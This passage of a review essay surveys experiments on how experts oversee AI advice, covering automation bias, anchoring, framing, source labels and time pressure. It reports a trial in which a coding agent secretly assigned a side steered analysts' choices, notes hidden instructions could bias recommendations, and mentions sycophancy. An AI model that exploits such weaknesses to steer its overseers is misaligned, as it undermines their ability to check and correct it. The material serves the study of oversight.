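| Most likely diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The adjusted difference in reasoning could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 20 points. It is an average over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors made no difference to the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read a wrong recommendation may have been even larger.

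Nobody required the physicians to use the model, so they were not merely following instructions. But the trial cannot show whether the training helped. As Sánchez notes, every participant had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so part of the difference may come from correct recommendations helping the comparison group.

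Physicians can also fail to benefit from a model that is right. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but the trial did not test these explanations. In Pakistan the physicians could read a prepared recommendation, which perhaps made both good and bad advice easier to adopt.

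### Skill, experience with AI and self-confidence

A radiologist with 15 years of practice, a physician who has taken a course on AI and an official who is confident in their judgment might all be considered experts, but for different reasons. *Task skill* is the ability to reach the right answer without help. *Experience with AI* includes knowing how such tools work and where they tend to fail. *Self-confidence* is how likely people think they are to be right, which may differ from how often they are right.

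An overseer may need all of these. Suppose a doctor is right on 85 percent of yes-or-no questions, an AI is right on 90 percent, and their errors are independent. Only the AI is right on 13.5 percent of the questions, and only the doctor is right on 8.5 percent. When they disagree, the AI is therefore right 61 percent of the time, so a doctor who knows nothing more about the case should accept its answer. A doctor who wrongly believes that they are right 95 percent of the time would put the AI's chance of being right at only 32 percent and overrule it. A doctor who has no idea how accurate the AI is cannot make the comparison. To do better than always following the AI, the doctor needs enough task skill to recognise the cases in which their own answer is more reliable.

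Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026), in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, studied where people of different skill levels look while a language model advises them. Thirteen people at a university searched a computer-generated building for victims while avoiding fire. They did one 15-minute mission alone and two with a model that gave directions on request. With the model's help, they earned more points and rescued more victims per move, but did not rescue reliably more victims in total.

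Eye tracking showed that people spent less time looking at the building and more looking at the chat window when they had the model. This drop was about 60 percent smaller among those classed as experts, who also scanned more actively. Oveisi and Manjunatha conclude that experts kept checking the model's guidance against their surroundings, whereas novices relied on it more passively.

The "experts" were participants who did well on tests of tracking moving objects and finding a shape among similar ones, not rescue workers. The classification reflects general visual attention, and it did not predict performance in the missions. The experiment included no planted errors, so it doesn't show whether the extra looking would have caught any. In Manzey's earlier experiment, people seem to have looked at the evidence against a wrong diagnosis without absorbing it. The novices in the rescue missions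 also had a good reason to attend to the model, because asking for its help briefly revealed the victims' health, which was otherwise hidden.

Experience with AI has a less obvious effect. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, based on features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

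Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI. The score combined quiz questions, experience of using AI or programming, and familiarity, meaning how much the person had heard about AI from friends, the news and other sources. They estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answer after 20 percent of the AI recommendations, compared with 25 percent for people with more background and 16 percent for those with the most. The rise was steepest for familiarity alone, where switching went from 19 to 29 percent before falling to 22 percent among the most familiar.

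The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Someone who has heard little about AI may distrust it, while someone who has heard mostly about its successes may trust it too much. People with a deeper background may know enough to question it.

The pattern is plausible, but the switching percentages don't measure over-reliance alone, because they include people who correctly abandoned a wrong answer. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, little better than guessing between two options, so many had little reason to defend their first answer. The downturn at the top relies on relatively few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The study didn't assign people their background in AI, so other differences between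 them could explain part of the curve. Horowitz and Kahn ran the survey in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, so "a little" knowledge of AI may mean something different now.

A later comparison shows how easily task skill and experience with AI are confused. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. They were nearly twice as likely to change them when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training, but the description made little difference to the civilians.

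Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI gave the cadets better-calibrated trust. The cadets scored higher on background in AI, but they were also much better at identifying aircraft, getting 77 percent right during practice, against 52 percent for the civilians. People who can identify the aircraft themselves can reject bad advice without knowing anything about AI. The cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians, and chatbots became widespread in between. The cadets' attention to testing would be sensible in real work, but in the experiment the description gave no information about whether a particular recommendation was right.

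Self-confidence is just as hard to isolate. Horowitz and Kahn measured it by success in the practice rounds, because participants saw how well they had done. With each additional correct practice answer, participants were about one percentage point less likely to switch their answer after AI advice. But participants who did better in practice were probably also better at the task, so skill could equally explain the result.

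In other settings, professionals can be more confident than their skill justifies. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examined more than 60,000 judgments by nearly 2,000 military and civilian national security officials and found widespread overconfidence. Task skill should help an overseer distinguish correct AI outputs from wrong ones, while confidence without skill should only make them more willing to override the AI.

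### Experts who were seldom misled

Some experts do much better than the radiologists and physicians. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players, some of whom had appeared on national game shows. The players formed nine teams and competed in two tournaments with the help of 16 AI agents, whose accuracy ranged from about 30 to 80 percent.

In one part of the game, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two AI agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. One question asked for the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team correctly answered nitrogen, and it kept that answer after one agent gave carbon with 93 percent confidence and the other gave nitrogen with 87 percent.

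Across 1,440 such decisions, the teams' own first answers were right 43 percent of the time, a randomly chosen agent was right 59 percent of the time, and the final answers were right 82 percent of the time. The teams gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one in only 1.7 percent of the cases where they could have. They kept a wrong answer when an AI offered a right one in 3.9 percent of such cases.

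The teams also improved with practice. Their share of wrong final answers fell from 28 to 18 percent over the rounds. When the two agents disagreed, teams chose the right one 27 percent of the time early on and 75 percent later. Gor and colleagues argue that this rules out blind deference, since teams that deferred blindly would have stayed near 50 percent. Some of the improvement may have come from choosing better agents, because teams picked new ones before each round and had seen how the others performed.

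Some situations were much harder for teams than the low averages suggest. When both agents agreed on the same wrong answer, teams gave up a right answer more than 10 percent of the time. When one agent repeated the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams failed to switch 64.5 percent of the time. These cases had little effect on the average, partly because in about half of all decisions the team had no answer or had little confidence in the one it had. In those decisions, where accepting help is easy, teams adopted an AI answer 96 percent of the time.

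The best players were not consistently the best overseers. Teams with moderate knowledge best balanced over-reliance and under-reliance, while one strong team accepted too little help and one weak team too much. By another measure, stronger players were better calibrated than weaker ones. The study had only nine teams, too few to settle whether stronger players oversee better. Players also tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question, although signs that the agent had understood the question were a better guide to whether it was right.

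In another part of the game, agents could answer without the team's approval, and a wrong answer cost points. Teams could silence an agent they distrusted. Eight of the nine teams gained points by doing so, but 73 percent of the time they acted later than was ideal. The players were therefore better at judging individual answers than at deciding when to silence an agent.

Several features of the game probably helped. The players committed to an answer first, which is a form of cognitive forcing, and could discuss the AI's answers with teammates. They also soon learned whether they had been right. A radiologist may find out about a missed cancer only when it causes symptoms months later, and so has much less chance to learn which of the AI's suggestions to doubt.

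Trivia answers are also easier to check than to produce. A player who cannot recall a name may recognise it when they see it and confirm that it fits the clues. But checking a suggested category for a mammogram takes much the same judgment as choosing one. Sánchez suggests a similar reason why AI has helped physicians more with finding abnormalities in images than with open-ended diagnosis, but describes it as an untested hypothesis.

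This may be why working in one's own field is not enough protection. The specialists in causal analysis who mostly followed a coding agent's preference were also working in their own field. But they were choosing between defensible methods, so no fact they could recall would have shown that the agent's preference was wrong.

Real stakes might help too. The trivia players cared about winning, and a wrong answer could lose them a match. The tournament shows that experts can resist wrong advice under favourable conditions. But it did not compare high stakes with low ones, and its players differed from the radiologists in their task, their feedback and the number of AI systems they could consult, so it does not show how much of this resistance was due to the stakes.

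## How framing moves the overseer: labels, arguments and who speaks first

The trivia players could check an agent's answer against the clues in the question. An analyst choosing between two sound statistical methods has no such check, and may rely on the agent's reasons for preferring one. Those reasons are part of the advice's *framing*, along with its apparent source, how confident it sounds and whether it comes before the overseer has formed a view. Framing can change what people decide even when the advice is no better or worse.

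### Four choices and a recommendation

In the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, each of the 50 specialists acted as lead analyst for the fictional farming cooperative. Some member farms had joined a subsidised advisory programme, and the analyst had to estimate how much it raised productivity, then recommend extending it to every farm or ending it. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 percent. Any estimate depends on the analyst's assumptions, because farms chose whether to join and those that did may have been better run to begin with.

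Turner lists the options for each decision:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Compare productivity levels, adjusted for other differences | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those enrolled |
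| How to weight the farms | By how much they produce | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the programme | Extend it |

Both options are defensible in each case. For example, weighting by production measures the programme's effect on the cooperative's total output, while equal weighting measures its effect on a typical farm.

Participants followed the agent's lean on 86 percent of the four analytical choices, but the lean had a much smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. It moved recommendations by about 17 percentage points, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.069). These figures imply a plausible range of roughly −1 to 35 points, so the trial cannot rule out either no effect or a large one.

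But the agent had already influenced the recommendation through the earlier choices. Using only which way the agent leaned on those four choices, the researchers could predict 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent from always guessing the more common one. One set of choices might put the gain at 5 percent and another at 2 percent, on opposite sides of the board's threshold. A participant who had arrived at 2 percent had a good reason to recommend ending the programme, whatever the agent then argued. The 82 percent is rough because the analysis was exploratory and the four leans can combine in 16 ways, leaving about three participants for each combination.

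Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, unlike the pilots who remembered warning signs that had never appeared. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. They may not have been hiding its role, since people usually give their reasons for a choice without saying where they learned them. But a manager who read these justifications could not have told how much the agent had contributed.

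The agent did not deceive anyone about the data. But KIberblick reports that the agent seldom explained why a competent specialist might choose the other option, and that participants often did not ask. In 39 percent of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. None of them suspected that someone had assigned the agent a side. Participants who always chose the option the agent favored were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

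According to 凤凰网, participants with more experience, higher self-rated expertise, more education or less trust in AI were not reliably less influenced by the agent. With 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate protective effect. All of them were also new to the subject, and almost a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. An experienced agricultural economist might have had firmer views about how to measure a farm's productivity.

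The trial used a single task with synthetic data, and the agent was instructed to argue for one side. An agent without such instructions might present the options more evenly, but it would still have preferences. When the agent wasn't assigned a side, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. The analysis plan was registered late, which matters more for the borderline result on the recommendation than for the large effect on the analytical choices.

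Analysts also worked better and faster with the agent. 凤凰网 reports that 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The coin flips decided only which side the agent took, so differences between the analysts who had an agent and those who didn't may explain part of this gap. But the difference in serious flaws is ninefold, so an organisation that took the agent away to protect its analysts' independence would probably get worse analyses.

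### Whether following a good argument is a failure

Neither option in these decisions was wrong, so one could argue that nothing failed. The agent made an honest case, the expert found it convincing, and the cooperative received a sound analysis. We wouldn't normally say that a scientist who takes a colleague's advice has lost control of the study.

The problem with this defence is that most participants would apparently have found the opposite case just as convincing. The merits of the two options did not depend on the coin, so they cannot explain why the coin changed the choice so often. Someone who had weighed the best arguments on both sides would have reached the same conclusion whichever side the agent took, but most participants heard only one side, and that was enough to decide their choice.

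This may do no harm in a single study. If an analyst has no preference between two methods, it matters little whether a coin, a colleague or an agent decides. It can do harm when many analysts use the same agent. Suppose experts working alone would split evenly between two methods. If ten teams chose independently, nine or more would agree only about 2 percent of the time. If all ten used an agent that favored the same method, and followed the agent 86 percent of the time, nine or more would agree about 58 percent of the time. Readers would probably see mostly one method across the ten studies and conclude that the profession had settled on it. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of such false consensus, including in research on AI safety.

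A company or an attacker who controlled the agent's hidden instructions could also push recommendations in a chosen direction without a single false statement.

Whether this counts as failed oversight therefore depends on why the organisation wants a person's approval. The participants did well if it wants competent analysis, but if it wants evidence that an expert reached the conclusion independently, most of their signatures were poor evidence. Erosion must have happened often in the trial, since the same people could not have preferred both options, but the results don't show in which decisions.

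### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

Experts may also respond differently to the same advice depending on where they think it came from. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in a familiar subject, with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a note attributing the mark to either a colleague or an AI system. The teacher also saw a list showing which of the five answers were correct, then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

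The mark was always wrong. The fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four of the five answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where one was correct. The researchers measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one, in either direction.

| Average distance from the fair grade | "Colleague" gave the 5 | "AI" gave the 5 | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark (fair grade 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 | +0.30 |
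| Lenient mark (fair grade 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 | −0.12 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers stayed further from the fair grade if they believed an AI had given it. The difference was 0.30 marks after adjustment for the teachers' subject, region and other characteristics, with a plausible range of about 0.1 to 0.5. Goulas and colleagues report this as a 22 percent increase over the baseline of 1.39 marks. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20 marks, or about 14 percent. Monash Business School, which employs one of the researchers, describes the effect in *AI blind spot* as a substantially lower likelihood of correction. But the 22 percent refers to the distance from the fair grade, not the share of teachers who left the mark unchanged.

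For lenient marks, the label made no statistically significant difference. The plausible range for its effect is about −0.6 to +0.4, too wide to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a combined analysis did find a significant difference between the two cases. Under either label, teachers corrected lenient marks less fully than harsh ones, perhaps because they were reluctant to give a student 2 out of 10.

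The AI label's effect on harsh marks was largest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It was close to zero among older teachers and those less confident with technology. This would be a concern for a school that chose its most enthusiastic AI users to check AI output. But the plausible ranges for some groups overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution about the differences.

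The researchers suggest that teachers took strictness as a sign that the AI was competent. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73 percent of the effect on harsh marks. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own grade, so they may have adjusted the rating to fit that grade. They also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI label made the grader seem more able.

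The teachers did not generally favour AI grading either. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5. Several wrote that a machine would not know about a student's illness or difficult home life. Evidently, teachers can dislike AI grading and still give an AI's harsh marks more weight than a colleague's.

The task was also unusually easy, since anyone could work out the fair grade by counting the correct answers. Goulas and colleagues designed it this way to measure how reluctant teachers were to overrule a mark, separately from how hard the error was to find. The label could matter more or less in ordinary marking, where the fair grade is less obvious. Each teacher graded only one fictional student and earned a charity €0.50, so the experiment cannot show how teachers would behave when a pupil's real grade was at stake.

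### Doctors who gave the AI too little weight

Other experts trust advice less when it comes from an AI. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to assess written cases of possible urinary tract infection. After the physicians gave their own judgment, some received an AI prediction and others received the result of a dipstick, a common urine test. They then judged the case again. The AI and the dipstick were equally accurate, but physicians changed their beliefs 41 percent less in response to the AI. If a dipstick result moved a doctor's estimate of infection by 20 percentage points, the AI would move it by about 12.

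Roughly a third of the physicians largely ignored the AI. Those who used it wrongly treated its positive and negative results as equally informative. When they saw both the AI prediction and a second signal that added nothing new, they counted the same evidence twice. As a result, the physicians prescribed more antibiotics when they had the AI signal, despite their scepticism.

The Danish and Greek results are compatible because the physicians compared the AI with a test they knew well, while the teachers compared it with an unnamed colleague. The signals in the Danish experiment were informative, so ignoring them was under-reliance. The same scepticism could have protected the physicians from planted errors, but the experiment did not test this.

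Radiologists may underuse AI in a similar way. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated them as independent of their own information, although both partly reflected the same image.

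How much an AI's agreement should raise a radiologist's confidence depends on how independent their judgments are. In a simplified case, suppose both put the odds of disease at four to one. If their judgments were independent and disease was initially as likely as not, the combined odds would be sixteen to one, a probability of 94 percent. If both relied on exactly the same features of the image, the AI would add nothing and the probability would stay at 80 percent. A radiologist can therefore give too little weight to the AI's disagreement and too much to its agreement.

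### Confident wording, roles and instructions

Language models usually state their answers without words such as "perhaps". *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites research in which people read such plain statements as confident. A model can therefore sound certain without saying that it is. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which how confident a model sounded affected how much people relied on it, and reliable expressions of doubt could improve people's accuracy.

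How much a model's hedges help an overseer depends on how reliably they mark wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and hedges on 25. If 15 of the hedged answers are wrong, an overseer who checks only those 25 can find 15 of the 20 errors. If the model hedges at random, the same check will find about five. In both cases, some errors remain among the answers that sound certain, and the overseer may trust those answers more because the model hedged on others.

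The way software displays uncertainty also affects oversight, and warning people about possible errors can reduce their own checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty shown for individual tokens (words or parts of words), for stated relationships between things, and for the answer as a whole. Marking tokens made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting its errors. Marking relationships did not increase agreement, but it made people click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they let the markings replace their own checking. Both the relationship markings and the overall rating made people less confident in their final answers.

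Organisations might also influence overseers by calling the AI a tool or a teammate, but the evidence is thin. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that describing a model as a companion changed what mental abilities people thought it had, but reported only "nuanced effects" on how much they relied on its answers. The study didn't test the label "teammate" or a task in which people oversee someone else's work. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* notes that empathetic or sociable language can make a system seem more competent. It is reasonable to expect that overseers would scrutinise a friendly "teammate" less, but this needs to be tested in an experiment with planted errors.

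Skitka's students did not make measurably fewer errors when the researchers ordered them to verify every directive. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a more recent experiment from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute, in which 416 people checked AI answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions. Their overall accuracy was 62.5 percent without an AI assistant and 61.7 or 64.5 percent with one, depending on the assistant. But when the AI was wrong, people caught the error 36.7 percent of the time without help and only 20.6 percent of the time with it.

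Neither experiment compares people told to find errors with people told to approve good work. Such a comparison would need to measure how often reviewers wrongly override the AI as well as how often they catch errors, since an instruction to find errors might only make them more suspicious.

The overseer's own prompt could also shape the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* cites evidence that training models on human feedback can increase sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. If an overseer reveals a preferred answer, the model might argue for it, and the overseer might mistake this for independent confirmation.

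*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested one version of this with data on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. An earlier study had found that human researchers' attitudes to immigration influenced their methods and, through them, their results. When the prompt gave two coding agents an anti-immigration belief, their average estimates did not detectably change. Both went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The agents changed some methodological decisions, but not in the way human researchers with such beliefs had. This is reassuring about one stated belief in one kind of analysis, but it is little evidence of how agents respond when an overseer argues with them for an hour and keeps asking for a different result.

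### Anchoring, persuasion and saved effort

*Anchoring* is the tendency for an initial number or suggestion to pull later judgments towards it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. They spun a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25 percent after a 10 and 45 percent after a 65, even though the wheel was irrelevant to the question. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people started from the number and adjusted away from it, but stopped too soon. Later psychologists proposed that an anchor also brings to mind facts that fit it.

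An AI's answer can work in the same way if it arrives first. KIberblick compares the coding agent to the person who makes the first proposal in a meeting. The others then adjust the details but seldom look for a completely different solution. In 77 percent of the decisions, the agent stated its side before the participant had taken one, and many participants probably had no view at that point. Professional experience does not remove anchoring. Manipulated listing prices swayed estate agents as much as students, even though the estate agents had worked in the business for an average of seven to nine years, according to The Transmitter.

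The teachers provide some of the clearest evidence that an anchor needs no supporting argument. They saw only the number 5 and everything they needed to work out the right grade. In the harsh version, their grades were still 1.4 to 1.6 marks from the fair one on average, about half the original three-mark error. No group graded the same work without a suggested mark, so part of that distance may reflect the teachers' own marking habits. They also deferred more to a harsh AI than to a harsh colleague, and since the number was the same under both labels, they must also have responded to the supposed source.

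Anchoring fits less well when a person has already taken a position. Participants in the farming trial who had done so switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed. If only first impressions mattered, these participants should have kept their own answers more often. Persuasion or deference to the agent's apparent knowledge seems a better explanation. But the agent usually spoke first, so the 60 percent probably comes from only a few dozen decisions. The result also gives some reason for caution about asking people for a judgment before showing them the AI's, because they may easily abandon their own.

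Arguments can persuade people who know that a machine may have produced them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, ran a survey experiment with 1,601 people on messages about public policy. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports that the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. It made no difference whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, although most participants believed the label. Unlike overseers, these readers had no duty to look for flaws, but a label that merely discloses AI authorship still seems unlikely to make an overseer resist a good argument.

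The experiment with Danish physicians helps to separate anchoring from distrust. All the physicians gave their own estimate before seeing a signal from either the AI or a dipstick test, so they could have anchored on that estimate and updated too little. Those who saw a dipstick result still updated much more than those who saw the AI's signal. Anchoring may have held back both groups, but it would have affected them equally, so distrust of the AI better explains the difference.

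People may also follow an agent because it saves work. Asking for the case against its suggestion and then choosing between the two takes longer than accepting the suggestion. That could explain why participants in the farming trial let so many decisions pass without taking a position or asking for alternatives. It could also explain the borrowed arguments, since copying a justification is easier than composing one, and an analyst may repeat the agent's reasoning without ever having found it persuasive. Saved effort explains less of the teachers' behaviour, because they only had to count five answers.

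All three explanations probably contribute, but these experiments cannot show how much each one does. To separate them, researchers could give some overseers a recommendation without reasons and others reasons without a recommendation, before or after they had formed a view. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) takes a step in this direction by showing participants advisers that matched their own values in the decision, in the reasons or in both, across eight everyday dilemmas. But it measures which advisers people prefer and what people would let those advisers do, not whether people catch bad advice. To test the saved-effort explanation, researchers would need to vary how much time or money people gain by agreeing.

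## Time pressure, effort and incentives

Agreeing with an AI is usually quicker than checking it, and can also be less work and less risky. Researchers have tested how much this matters by setting deadlines, making corrections take more work and paying people for right answers.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. One common sequencing method requires at least 25 percent tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true figure.

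In both rounds, the experts judged half of the 20 images with a ten-second countdown and the other half at their own pace. The AI, a working cell-detection program, was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, experts moved their estimate across the 25 percent line to agree with the AI. This corrected a wrong judgment 29 times and overturned a right one 38 times (the reported 7 percent rate). By this measure, these changes did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI.

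| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Pull of the AI's estimate (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Participants abandoned correct judgments after wrong advice equally often with and without the countdown. But with so few cases, the experiment could have missed a rise or fall of about four percentage points. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these errors more severe, because the average error was 8.4 points larger with the countdown. But the errors varied so much in size that this difference could be due to chance. A rough calculation puts its plausible range at about −4 to 21 points.

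The evidence that the countdown increased the AI's influence is stronger because it comes from nearly all of the assessments. The rise from 0.48 to 0.54 is small but statistically significant (p = 0.017).

The researchers also used *mixed models* to examine how much the AI's estimate influenced the experts' final estimates. Each expert made 20 of the 560 assessments, and some experts tend to give higher estimates than others. A mixed model accounts for this, unlike an ordinary regression, by giving each expert a personal starting level while estimating one effect of the AI's number for everybody. An AI estimate that was ten points higher raised the expert's final estimate by about 4.1 points without a time limit and 4.8 points with the countdown. The corresponding effect of the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 5.7 points without a time limit to 5.0 with the countdown.

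Part of this change may be sensible, because the experts were less accurate on their own when they had to hurry, so their own view deserved less weight. A hurried first estimate is also a less reliable record of what an expert thinks, so it would predict the second estimate less well even if the expert trusted the AI no more than before.

A second mixed model related the AI's pull to experience, in four bands from under five years to over 15. The predicted pull fell by 0.06 with each band, so the most experienced experts would move about 0.18 less on the 0-to-1 scale than the least experienced. Only two participants had less than five years of experience, so the comparison at that end is weak. Experts who move less towards the AI also do not necessarily oversee it better.

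Experts who were more confident when working alone depended slightly less on the AI. Those who were more confident when using it depended on it more, although agreeing with it may have made them confident.

### Why a deadline can increase or reduce reliance

Experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rieger and Manzey (2022), *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, as evidence that people can rely less on automation when time is short. In its two laboratory experiments, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen each X-ray of luggage. Some worked alone, while others had an automated aid of high or low reliability.

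When the aid gave advice before people inspected the image, time pressure reduced accuracy both with and without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure reduced accuracy only for people without the aid. Neither experiment showed the improvement expected if hurried people had simply followed a reliable aid.

Time pressure can improve people's performance with a highly reliable aid, according to a 2009 finding by Rice and Keller described in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*. People with enough time tended to ignore the aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply with it and performed as well as the aid or better.

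The type of decision may explain some of the disagreement. A pathologist estimating a percentage can move part of the way towards the AI's figure, so a slightly stronger influence from the AI would show up in the estimate. A luggage screener has to either clear the bag or stop it, so the same small increase would often leave the decision unchanged.

The timing of the advice probably matters too. A screener who sees it first has to take it in and search the image within the same 4.5 seconds. If the advice comes afterwards, the screener has already spent that time searching and can use the advice to catch what they missed.

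A pathologist could verify the AI's percentage by counting cells, but not in ten seconds. People who can't check advice in the time they have must either trust it or ignore it. They will probably trust it if they doubt their own judgment, and ignore it if reading it takes time they need to examine the image. This would reconcile the results, but neither Rosbach's experiment nor Rieger and Manzey's directly varied how much time or effort checking took.

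In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested people who could not check a system's answers by looking at the evidence again. They showed 129 adults pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After the faces disappeared, participants gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer. The researchers had told them that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

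The system's help raised average accuracy from 65 to 79 percent, with the largest gain on pairs shown for two seconds. Participants changed their answer on 17.7 percent of those pairs and 14.8 percent of pairs shown for ten seconds. Their first answers were worse when they had only two seconds, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more chances to switch. The higher rate of switching therefore does not show that hurried people were more deferential.

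When the system was wrong, its answer reduced the number of correct responses by 44 percent with two seconds of viewing time and by 31 percent with ten. The difference between the two viewing times was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each, so Hua and colleagues could easily have missed a real effect. Participants' certainty was more clearly related to whether they switched to the system's wrong answer. They switched on 33 percent of the error trials where they had called their first answer a guess, and on 7 percent of those where they had been definite.

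In a military planning simulation by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, people matched missiles to missions with the help of an automated planner. When the researchers tightened the time requirements near the end, participants used the planner more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. This increased use is not evidence that they checked the planner's work less carefully.

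The broadest evidence on wrong advice under time pressure comes from *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which describes three experiments on reasoning. More than 1,300 people took part (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). In the experiment that added time pressure, accurate AI advice reduced the harm from hurrying, while faulty advice lowered accuracy with or without time pressure. Shaw and Nave also found that using the AI made people more confident, even after errors.

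### When overruling the AI takes extra work

An overseer who rejects an AI's answer often has to supply a better one. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this discourages corrections. In the study, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves.

Each worker saw ten tables, with a proposed figure for each. Everyone could mark a figure as wrong, but half of the workers had to type in the correct one when they did. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a planted error.

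Workers who had to type the right figure made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. It was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others, and the difference disappeared after controlling for other factors. In signal detection terms, the extra step seems to have made people more reluctant to override the AI without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. It may also have prevented some mistakes, because a worker who looks for the right figure may discover that the AI already had it. Whether the reluctance does harm depends on how serious a missed error is compared with a false correction.

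Typing one number takes little effort. Some organisations might ask reviewers to justify an override in writing or consult a colleague, while approval takes a single click. These extra steps could discourage corrections much more, but Beck and colleagues did not test them.

The type of error mattered much more than the extra typing. Workers caught 82 percent of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits, and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong year or category of emissions. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that required them to understand the rules about which emissions count. Making corrections easier would not help someone who doesn't recognise the error.

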